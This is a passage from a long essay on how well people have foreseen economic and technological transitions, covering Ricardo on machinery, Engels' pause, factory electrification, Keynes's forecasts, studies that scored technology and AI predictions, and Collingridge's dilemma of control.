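| Trillions of copies of a few docile minds do most of the work | Brain copying also works, and docile minds turn out to be the most productive |

The claim about a single wage sets a limit on what can happen. It holds whenever its conditions do, so a forecaster can rely on it without knowing who will invent the machine or when. The claim about owners concerns the direction of change. It is less secure, because taxes or public ownership could reverse that direction, but it does not depend on exactly how the machines think. The claim about docile minds describes a particular outcome, and almost any surprise could make it false. Five independent assumptions that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a one in three chance of all being true.

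The limits that Vinge, Popper, Maxwell and Jedlička describe apply mainly to particular events, such as a discovery, a riot or the passing of a law. We can still make conditional statements about scarcity and incentives, and these can be important. For example, if machines come to do every job more cheaply than people, most people will need an income from something other than work. But we can't predict from economics alone whether they will get it from property, from a government or not at all.

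## What did people foresee of the Industrial Revolution?

The Industrial Revolution is the only one of Hanson's transitions that people wrote about while it was happening. Nobody knows what the first farmers expected of farming, but Britain's leading economists published their views on growth, wages and population as the country industrialised. They were wrong about growth, but one of them was largely right about how machines could hurt workers.

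### Why the economists ruled out lasting growth

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all thought that growth had to end. The historian E. A. Wrigley explains their reasoning in an article for VoxEU. Production needs land, labour and capital, and a country can increase its labour and capital but has only so much land. Land then supplied nearly everything, including food, wool, leather and timber. Even metals depended on it, because smelters burned charcoal, which is made from wood. To produce more, people had to farm worse land or work the same land harder, and either way each extra worker added less than the last. If doubling the workers on a piece of land raises its output by 41 per cent, output per worker falls by 29 per cent.

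Smith concluded that a country that had grown as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed would probably have very low wages and profits. Ricardo thought that the laws of nature would make this condition permanent. Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, as 1, 2, 4, 8, while food supply grows at best arithmetically, as 1, 2, 3, 4 (Wrigley, 2003).

The argument was sound for every economy that had existed until then. Plants capture less than half a per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, and people depended on plants for food, fodder and fuel. Had Britain gone on smelting with charcoal, producing as much iron as it did in the mid-nineteenth century would have required woodland over the entire country. Coal removed this limit, because it holds the energy of plants that grew over millions of years. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales show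 how early the change began:

| Decade | Coal's share of energy use | Total energy use (1560s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 11% | 1 |
| 1700–09 | 50% | 2.6 |
| 1750–59 | 61% | 3.5 |
| 1800–09 | 79% | 7.9 |
| 1850–59 | 92% | 28 |

When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal already supplied more than 60 per cent of the country's energy, but mostly as heat. Movement still came largely from human and animal muscle, which depended on the land for food, until engineers developed steam engines good enough to replace muscle. The economists' forecast therefore failed in the way Popper's argument would suggest, because people around them were finding a new source of growth.

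People at the time had no growth figures, and such figures would have given them little warning. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) estimates that output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. At that rate it rises by about a sixth over a working life of forty years, an increase that a few bad harvests or a war could easily hide. Research reviewed in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) also points to a gradual acceleration.

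Population grew so fast after 1770 that, by the standards of earlier centuries, real wages in 1820 should have been about 25 per cent lower as a result. Instead, they had risen by about 12 per cent. This was a striking sign that the old limit was giving way, and evidence against Malthus, but it was almost impossible to see because it consisted of a fall in wages that had not happened. According to Wrigley, Karl Marx's generation was the first to fully appreciate that output was rising fast and would probably go on rising.

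### Ricardo changes his mind about machines

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he argued that machines could reduce the amount available for wages. He also withdrew his long-standing support for the view that machines benefit every class. He had reasoned that if stocking makers could produce four times as many stockings and customers wanted only twice as many, some workers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had paid them would soon employ them to make something else.

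In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages each year. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves him £2,000 in profit and enough to pay the same wages again. One year, he sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of the year, he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, only £5,500 is left for wages, a fall of 58 per cent, and more than half of his workers lose their jobs. The remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover those wages and his profit.

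Workers believed that machines often harmed them before Ricardo concluded that this belief was "not founded on prejudice and error". Maneschi describes how large parts of the working class saw machinery as a threat to their livelihood, and the Luddites were breaking machines ten years before Ricardo published his chapter on machinery.

Other economists thought this danger was rare. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), argued that machinery could lower general wages in only two cases. One was Ricardo's, in which building the machine takes workers away from producing what workers consume. In the other, the machine consumes more of those goods than it produces. Ricardo had described a similar case, in which a farmer feeds his horses the food that used to support fifty of his hundred men. Senior disputed how often Ricardo's argument applied, not its logic, and nobody at the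 time had the statistics to settle the question.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery, since he thought capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. He also admitted that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real discoveries were gradual. He expected machines to make goods cheaper, owners to save more of their income, and their new investments to "soon" restore the demand for labour.

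### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described industrial England as a country where manufacturers grew rich while workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares how much British workers produced with what their wages could buy:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
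| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Malthus, Ricardo, Engels and Marx all expected real wages to stay roughly constant as the economy grew. Malthus and Ricardo thought that if wages rose, people would have more children, which would increase competition for work. Marx thought that labour-saving technology would hold down the demand for workers. On Allen's figures, they described their own time well but were wrong about what came next. Wages began to catch up around the time of Engels' book and the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), and then rose for longer than they ever had before.

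Allen explains both periods with one model. New industries and growing cities needed much capital, which was scarce, so profits rose and wages stalled. Capitalists invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology and wages rose with output. This is close to the recovery that Ricardo had predicted, but it took decades. In Allen's simulations, the stall in wages nearly disappears if the population does not grow, because the economy then has fewer new workers to equip. Yet population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so Malthus was at most half right.

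Workers' recovery during the Industrial Revolution does not guarantee that they would recover from another transition. Allen's model assumes that capital and labour are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so more capital eventually increases the workers' share of income. In Nordhaus's simulated singularity, the elasticity is above 1, so more capital keeps reducing that share.

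Some historians explain the pause by accidents instead, including bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the duties that kept grain expensive until 1846. Others doubt that there was much of a pause. Crafts recalculated the growth of output per worker by Allen's method and got 39 per cent instead of 46, and he lists four estimates of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages |
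|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using his own price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

In *Unreal wages*, Humphries and Weisdorf estimated wages from payments to workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output. Allen replies that wages stall for a time even in Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates.

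Crafts disagrees with Allen about who gained. In Allen's data, labour's share of national income fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860. Crafts finds that it rose to 60.2 per cent. The difference comes mainly from prices. Cotton cloth and other British exports were quickly getting cheaper, while workers' cost of living fell more slowly. Wages had roughly kept pace with output per worker by 1830 when measured by the prices of what the country produced, but not when measured by the prices of what workers bought. The share of profits did rise, from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners.

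It is fairly well established that workers' living standards lagged behind output for several decades, but much less certain that factory owners gained at the workers' expense. Crafts warns economists who worry about AI that they would need to look beyond the Industrial Revolution for an example of labour-saving technology drastically cutting labour's share of income.

### From the first electric motor to the electric factory

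Someone who correctly identifies an important invention may still wait a long time for its effects. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's comparison with an observer in 1900. Edison's lamp was then about twenty years old, but only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery.

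An American factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, according to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*. Electricity's share of factory power did not pass 50 per cent until about 1919, but it was nearly 80 per cent by 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups.

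Factory buildings were a major reason for the delay in benefiting from electricity. A steam engine turned long iron shafts under the factory ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Most of the benefit came later, when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still made money.

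Electricity was not the only cause of the surge in the 1920s. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to general prices than a decade before, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. Power from central stations had also become much cheaper. Someone in 1900 would have had to foresee all this to date the surge correctly, although David thought the advantages of the new factories were "clear enough in principle".

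### Keynes looks a century ahead

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known long-range forecast of the industrial era in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote it during a depression, when many people thought the great age of progress was over. He observed that in the four thousand years before 1700, the average person's standard of living was never more than twice as high in one period as in another. He then asked what a hundred years of continued progress would bring.

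In the same essay he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times their 1930 level by 2030, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. By 2018, output per head had passed four times its 1930 level in Britain and five times in the United States. The forecast was right, which is remarkable for a century that included a world war, though its range was wide, with the top twice the bottom.

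Keynes also expected people to have far less work to do. He suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because he thought three hours a day would satisfy most people's need to work, in a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work. According to AIER, an American research institute, British workers in about 1930 had 65.5 of their 112 waking hours a week free from work. A fifteen-hour week would have raised that to 97 hours, an increase of 48 per cent. The actual increase has been about half that, which leaves a working week of roughly 31 hours.

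Keynes's forecast was more accurate for leisure over a whole lifetime than for the working week. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that the time a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011, somewhat more than Keynes would have expected. People took much of this time as retirement, because they lived longer and stopped work well before they died. Retirement also helps explain why the working week did not shrink further, since people have to earn enough to pay for it.

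Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) offers another explanation, that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. This probably explains part of the difference, because people whose pay hardly rises cannot easily afford to work less. But it does not explain why so many well-paid people still work long hours.

The forecast of living standards was easier to get right because it concerned only an average. Keynes did not have to know which industries would grow or who would own them, and rapid progress in one could make up for slow progress in another. He also had more than a century of industrial growth to extrapolate from. The fifteen-hour week required people to receive a share of the gains, prefer free time to more goods, and take that time each week instead of in retirement. It also required employers and governments to spread the remaining work widely,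 as he hoped they would.

Smith and Ricardo also extrapolated from the economy they knew, but that economy was changing from one growth mode to another, so even their forecasts of the average failed. Ricardo better predicted the effects of machines, reasoning from an employer's incentives, which did not require a growth rate.

### Foreseen, mistimed and missed

| Effect | Who wrote about it | Result |
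|---|---|---|
| Machines can cost workers their jobs and leave profits intact | Ricardo, after the Luddites | Foreseen, though its scale is disputed |
| Living standards four to eight times as high by 2030 | Keynes | Foreseen |
| Invested profits restore the demand for labour | Ricardo | Foreseen, but it took decades, and he expected it "soon" |
| A much shorter working week by 2030 | Keynes | Right direction, about half the predicted change |
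| Growth that continues for generations | Smith, Malthus, Ricardo | Missed: they thought land would stop it |
| Wages that keep rising while population grows | Malthus, Ricardo, Marx | Missed: they expected wages to stagnate |

The Industrial Revolution shows that very able observers can live through a transition without recognising it, but one case cannot show how often this happens. These writers are also a poor sample, because later readers remember them for their influence rather than their accuracy, and some forgotten pamphleteer may have predicted everything. Keynes is hardly a witness to the transition, since he wrote when industrial growth was well established. Larger collections of modern forecasts allow a fairer count of successes and failures.

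A transition that took years instead of generations would be much easier to notice. People can't see growth of 0.4 per cent a year without good statistics, but everyone would notice an economy that doubled every year. Ricardo's example would also become more realistic, because his reassurance that machines arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings would no longer hold if employers could replace much of their workforce within a year or two.

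How long workers would have to wait for wages to recover depends on what causes the delay. Between 1780 and 1840 the British economy went through about one and a half doublings. If wages lag for a fixed number of doublings because investment has to catch up, an economy that doubled every three months would get through the lag in less than five months. But people could not retrain or move house sixty or a hundred times as fast as before, and a few months without pay can ruin a family with no savings. Old buildings and habits could also slow the transition itself, as they did when factories adopted electricity. That delay would be shorter for software that runs on computers people already own than for machines that need new factories.

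## How accurate have forecasts of technology been?

Measuring how often forecasts succeed takes more than the predictions of a few famous economists. Someone has to collect many dated predictions, wait until the dates have passed, and have other people score all of them. Researchers have seldom done this for forecasts of technology more than ten years ahead. The hit rates they report range from 14 to 89 per cent, and much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were scored.

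### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities score the list independently. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good prediction that had come true, a 3 to one that had not come true yet, a 4 to one that was wrong, and a 5 to one where they could not imagine what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

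The experts gave some of their best scores to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in any other field. Albright attributes the difference to computing and communications having already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, with lower costs letting more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

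A long trend did not guarantee an accurate forecast, though. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, and then they stopped. The economist John Kay made this point about the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more change than happened, except in electronics, where they would have expected too little.

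Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected at least nine in ten to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. His best evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, to which they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That range goes up to odds of five to one, or a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the items on the main list more likely still.

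Albright's pass mark could be harsh. If seven experts gave a forecast 2 and the eighth gave it 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. The rule could also be generous, because a forecast with four scores of 1 and four of 3 would average exactly 2 and pass, although only half the experts thought it had come true. A gentler rule would probably raise the 45 per cent figure, but the figure would have to double to match Kahn and Wiener's confidence.

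### What counts as a hit

Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, then chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of what ground warfare would be like in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each forecast. The average score was 0.76.

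Forecasts about information technology were again more accurate. Those about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

The same scores give quite different hit rates under different rules:

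| Rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Forecasts that scored above 0.5 | 73% |
| Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| Forecasts that scored 0.5 or more | 81% |
| Forecasts that pointed to a promising area of research | 89% |

The last rule is far too lenient for most purposes. It would credit someone who predicted in 1970 that fusion power stations would be running by 2000, because scientists are still making progress on fusion. Even the stricter rules required only that some country had tested a working system, offered it for sale or tried it in the field. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because an army may not adopt a weapon until a war makes it necessary. But they therefore measured whether engineers could build something, which is easier to predict than whether anyone would use it.

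The collection also includes forecasts that contradict each other. In the novel and a magazine article, combat aircraft carried powerful lasers, while a defence analyst expected no laser weapons on aircraft or vehicles. A list that contains both forecasts will usually be partly right whatever happens, but a planner in the 1990s had to choose between them.

Kott and Perconti did not penalise forecasters for failing to predict something. They call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since a country can suffer as badly from a weapon it never imagined as from one it wrongly expected. They still concluded that long-term forecasts can be quite accurate, and repeated the figure of "76% or better" for NATO planners in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). Ignoring missed developments matters even more when judging forecasts of a singularity, because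 a list made in 1700 could have been right about every improvement to ploughs and sailing ships and still have left out the steam engine.

The lowest hit rate, 14 per cent, comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite. That rate is for forecasts made 11 or more years ahead; for shorter horizons it was 38 to 39 per cent. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2020 therefore had to come true between 2011 and 2029. If the technology arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail under this rule but pass under Kott and Perconti's. Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent may come from the difference between predicting when something will happen and predicting that it will happen by a certain date. Fye and colleagues found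 that experts were better at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

### Kurzweil's predictions, marked by himself and others

Kurzweil has published many dated predictions, so his are easier to check than those of most people who write about the singularity. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong divided the description of 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers scored them, and a separate group did so through Youtopia, a volunteering site.

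| Scorer | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Kurzweil, first count | 94% (102 of 108) | – |
| Kurzweil, second count | 86% (127 of 147) | – |

The predictions for 2019 were less accurate. Thirty-four volunteers scored 105 statements, and about 24 per cent of their verdicts were true or weakly true, while 65 per cent were false or weakly false. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality. The predictions for 2019 looked twice as far ahead as the earlier set and were right roughly half as often, although different people scored the two sets.

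Kurzweil and his scorers disagree partly about what counts as one prediction. He expected intelligent roads for long-distance travel by 2009, but wrote that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, giving the passage a hit rate of 50 per cent although its only bold claim was wrong. Counting statements separately can also lower a forecaster's score. If four predictions all depend on one assumption that fails, the scorer records four misses instead of one.

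Vague wording leaves even more to the scorer's judgment. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 the employee's own learning would make up a growing part of most jobs. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, could not work out what Kurzweil meant. Suppose that 40 of 100 predictions are plainly true, 40 are plainly false and 20 are vague. A scorer who counts the vague ones as true reports 60 per cent accuracy, and one who counts them as false reports 40. Forecasters who score themselves know what they meant, so they will tend to count their vague predictions as true.

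### Why so few long-range records are any use

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored many varied forecasts over ten years or more without serious flaws, and found none. The paper gives an example from 1964, when forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, that forecast came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

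Forecasts that give numbers are easier to score, but the result still depends on how much error the scorer allows. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. That forecast counts as correct if the scorer allows an error of 5 per cent, but not 2 per cent.

Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so scorers cannot tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident, having claimed 90 per cent confidence, or had accurately claimed 50. Scorers also rarely know how hard the questions were. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which forecasters in 1981 considered 18 statements about mental health care and predicted that nine would come true by 2011 and nine would not. The forecasters were right about 13, or 72 per cent. A person tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty. Kurzweil's predictions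 cannot be compared with a baseline in this way, because nobody knows how often a well-informed reader in 1999 would have been right.

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems. Organisers write precise questions, collect probabilities from forecasters, and score every answer on a fixed date. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such tournaments to identify "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on questions about world affairs. But most questions in his best-known project were about events only one to six months ahead. A good record on them is weak evidence that someone can forecast ten years ahead, let alone foresee a new growth mode.

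### Forecasts of AI since 2021

AI benchmarks are well suited to forecasting tournaments because they produce exact scores within a year or two. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. By the second year the AI experts had corrected much of their error, but the superforecasters had not.

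A larger tournament in 2022, about threats to human survival, had a similar result. It included many questions about the near future, and *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had an answer by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, writes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that it hopes the questions for 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

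Forecasters who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions of 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
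| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly close, apart from Cybench. The forecast of AI companies' annualized revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) was barely half the true figure, while the forecast of public concern was about three times too high. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would still have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion. The 421 forecasters did not expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year, although half of them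 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected the least progress, and that AI experts had expected more but still too little. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had scored 94 per cent by September.

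The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had thought AI had only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of that rank by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

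A review of forecasts made before their deadlines have passed will find too many underestimates. If someone predicts revenue of $90 billion by December, revenue could pass that figure in July and show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can be sure it was too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 was still open when he wrote, and he thought it might be too high. This bias can't explain the results in mathematics, where the predicted dates were decades too late.

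Todd made his formal predictions for the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public about the same topics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts that by 2030 AI will use 7 per cent of American electricity, assist in 18 per cent of working hours, and be a daily companion to 15 per cent of adults. They also gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The forecasts vary widely, with about half of the variation coming from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who plans around AI assisting in 18 per cent of working hours should therefore also plan for much higher and much lower figures.

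### Which methods did better

Expertise alone has not made forecasts much more accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was not related to it. In Steinhardt's experiment, however, experts had an advantage by the second year, after they had seen how wrong their earlier forecasts were.

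Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that early gains on a benchmark are better measured in proportions than in percentage points. If a score doubles every six months from 2 per cent, it reaches 32 per cent in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2 to 4 per cent and expects two more points every six months would predict only 10 per cent.

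Following the latest and fastest trend worked well for forecasting AI benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, but it would have greatly overestimated new computing capacity, which grew sixfold in 2023 and then slowed. Forecasters have to know in advance which trends will last, a difficulty that Albright's and Kay's comparisons also raise.

A detailed scenario can also be useful if it includes numbers. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an intelligence explosion over the next few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, which means that a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, but the result agrees with Todd's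 view that the boldest forecasters only slightly overestimated the pace. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

AI systems are now good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best systems are about as accurate as the median superforecaster. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the spring of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that most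 of the questions resolved so far are short-range and have plenty of data. The objection is fair, though the company has an interest in making it. AI systems that are good at forecasting next month's events still have only two past economic transitions to learn from when predicting the effects of another.

### Jobs and other social effects

Wise also found that Americans had predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. One reason is that people may not want what engineers can build. Kay wrote in 1998 that automated grocery stores were technically feasible "but we don't want them". Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The technology existed by then, but both predictions were false. They seem to have come true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic, which was not part of his argument.

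Predictions of job losses from AI have often confused these two questions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about AI's effect on the job. Even if AI had read every scan better than a person by 2021, hospitals might still have needed radiologists for other parts of the work, or needed more of them because cheaper scans led doctors to order more scans.

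A bolder later claim, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. This did not happen. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* listed 11 prominent predictions about AI. Of the five that had reached their deadlines, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were Hinton's prediction and the predictions that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

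Selection and scoring largely explain why the ledger's score of one in five seems to contradict Todd's view that AI companies' leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The ledger is a selection of the most striking predictions, so someone who expects employment to stay much the same is unlikely to appear in it. It also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true a year late. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months, so many promises could miss their deadlines and still be roughly right about the direction.

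Less dramatic forecasts of AI's effects on work have done well so far. Todd and most of the forecasters he compared expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. They slightly underestimated use, expecting AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. However, a forecast of no large effect yet would be right in most years. A forecaster in 1900 who said electricity would not transform factory productivity within two years would have been right, but that forecast would not have helped predict when the surge of the 1920s would come.

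A single occupation such as call-centre work would be a better test than the whole economy, because much of that work consists of conversations that chatbots can attempt. Even then, the result would depend on whether employment was compared with its earlier level or its earlier trend. Suppose call-centre employment had been growing by 3 per cent a year and then fell by a total of 5 per cent over three years. The occupation would be far from disappearing, but employment would be about 13 per cent below the earlier trend. If the fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, the timing alone would not prove that chatbots had caused it.

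Whether a forecast of job losses looks right could also depend on which country's statistics are used to check it. If companies in rich countries cut staff and sent part of the remaining work to cheaper countries, employment could fall worldwide but rise in the countries that received the work.

Even an accurate forecast of total employment could miss much of the harm, because someone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one still counts as employed.

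## What can be prepared in advance?

Forecasters have been better at predicting what technology would do than when it would do it. People preparing for its effects therefore have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late, when the effects may be hard to undo. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. People can still redirect a young technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

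The knowledge comes too late because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only once people have deployed it widely and built it into their social and economic life. For example, people learn what cars do to a city by building roads and suburbs for them, and by then they can't easily manage without cars.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

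Because Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve the problem, he wanted people to prefer technologies whose faults they could find quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the features he thought make this hard: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. But the same features often make a technology cheaper if the forecast behind it is right, so choosing a more flexible one can cost more.

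Suppose a country expects to need ten more units of electricity over the next ten years. One large power station would supply them all for £800 million, while ten small stations, built one a year, would cost £100 million each. If the forecast is right, the large station saves £200 million. If demand stops growing after three years, the small stations save £500 million, because only three will have been built. The small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of demand stopping then is above about 29 per cent.

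Collingridge also warned that acting on a mistaken forecast can hide the mistake. If planners expect demand for electricity to grow and build plenty of generating capacity, the ample supply encourages people to use more, and the forecast seems to have been right.

His advice applies unevenly to AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. AI data centres are large, expensive and specialised, all features he distrusted.

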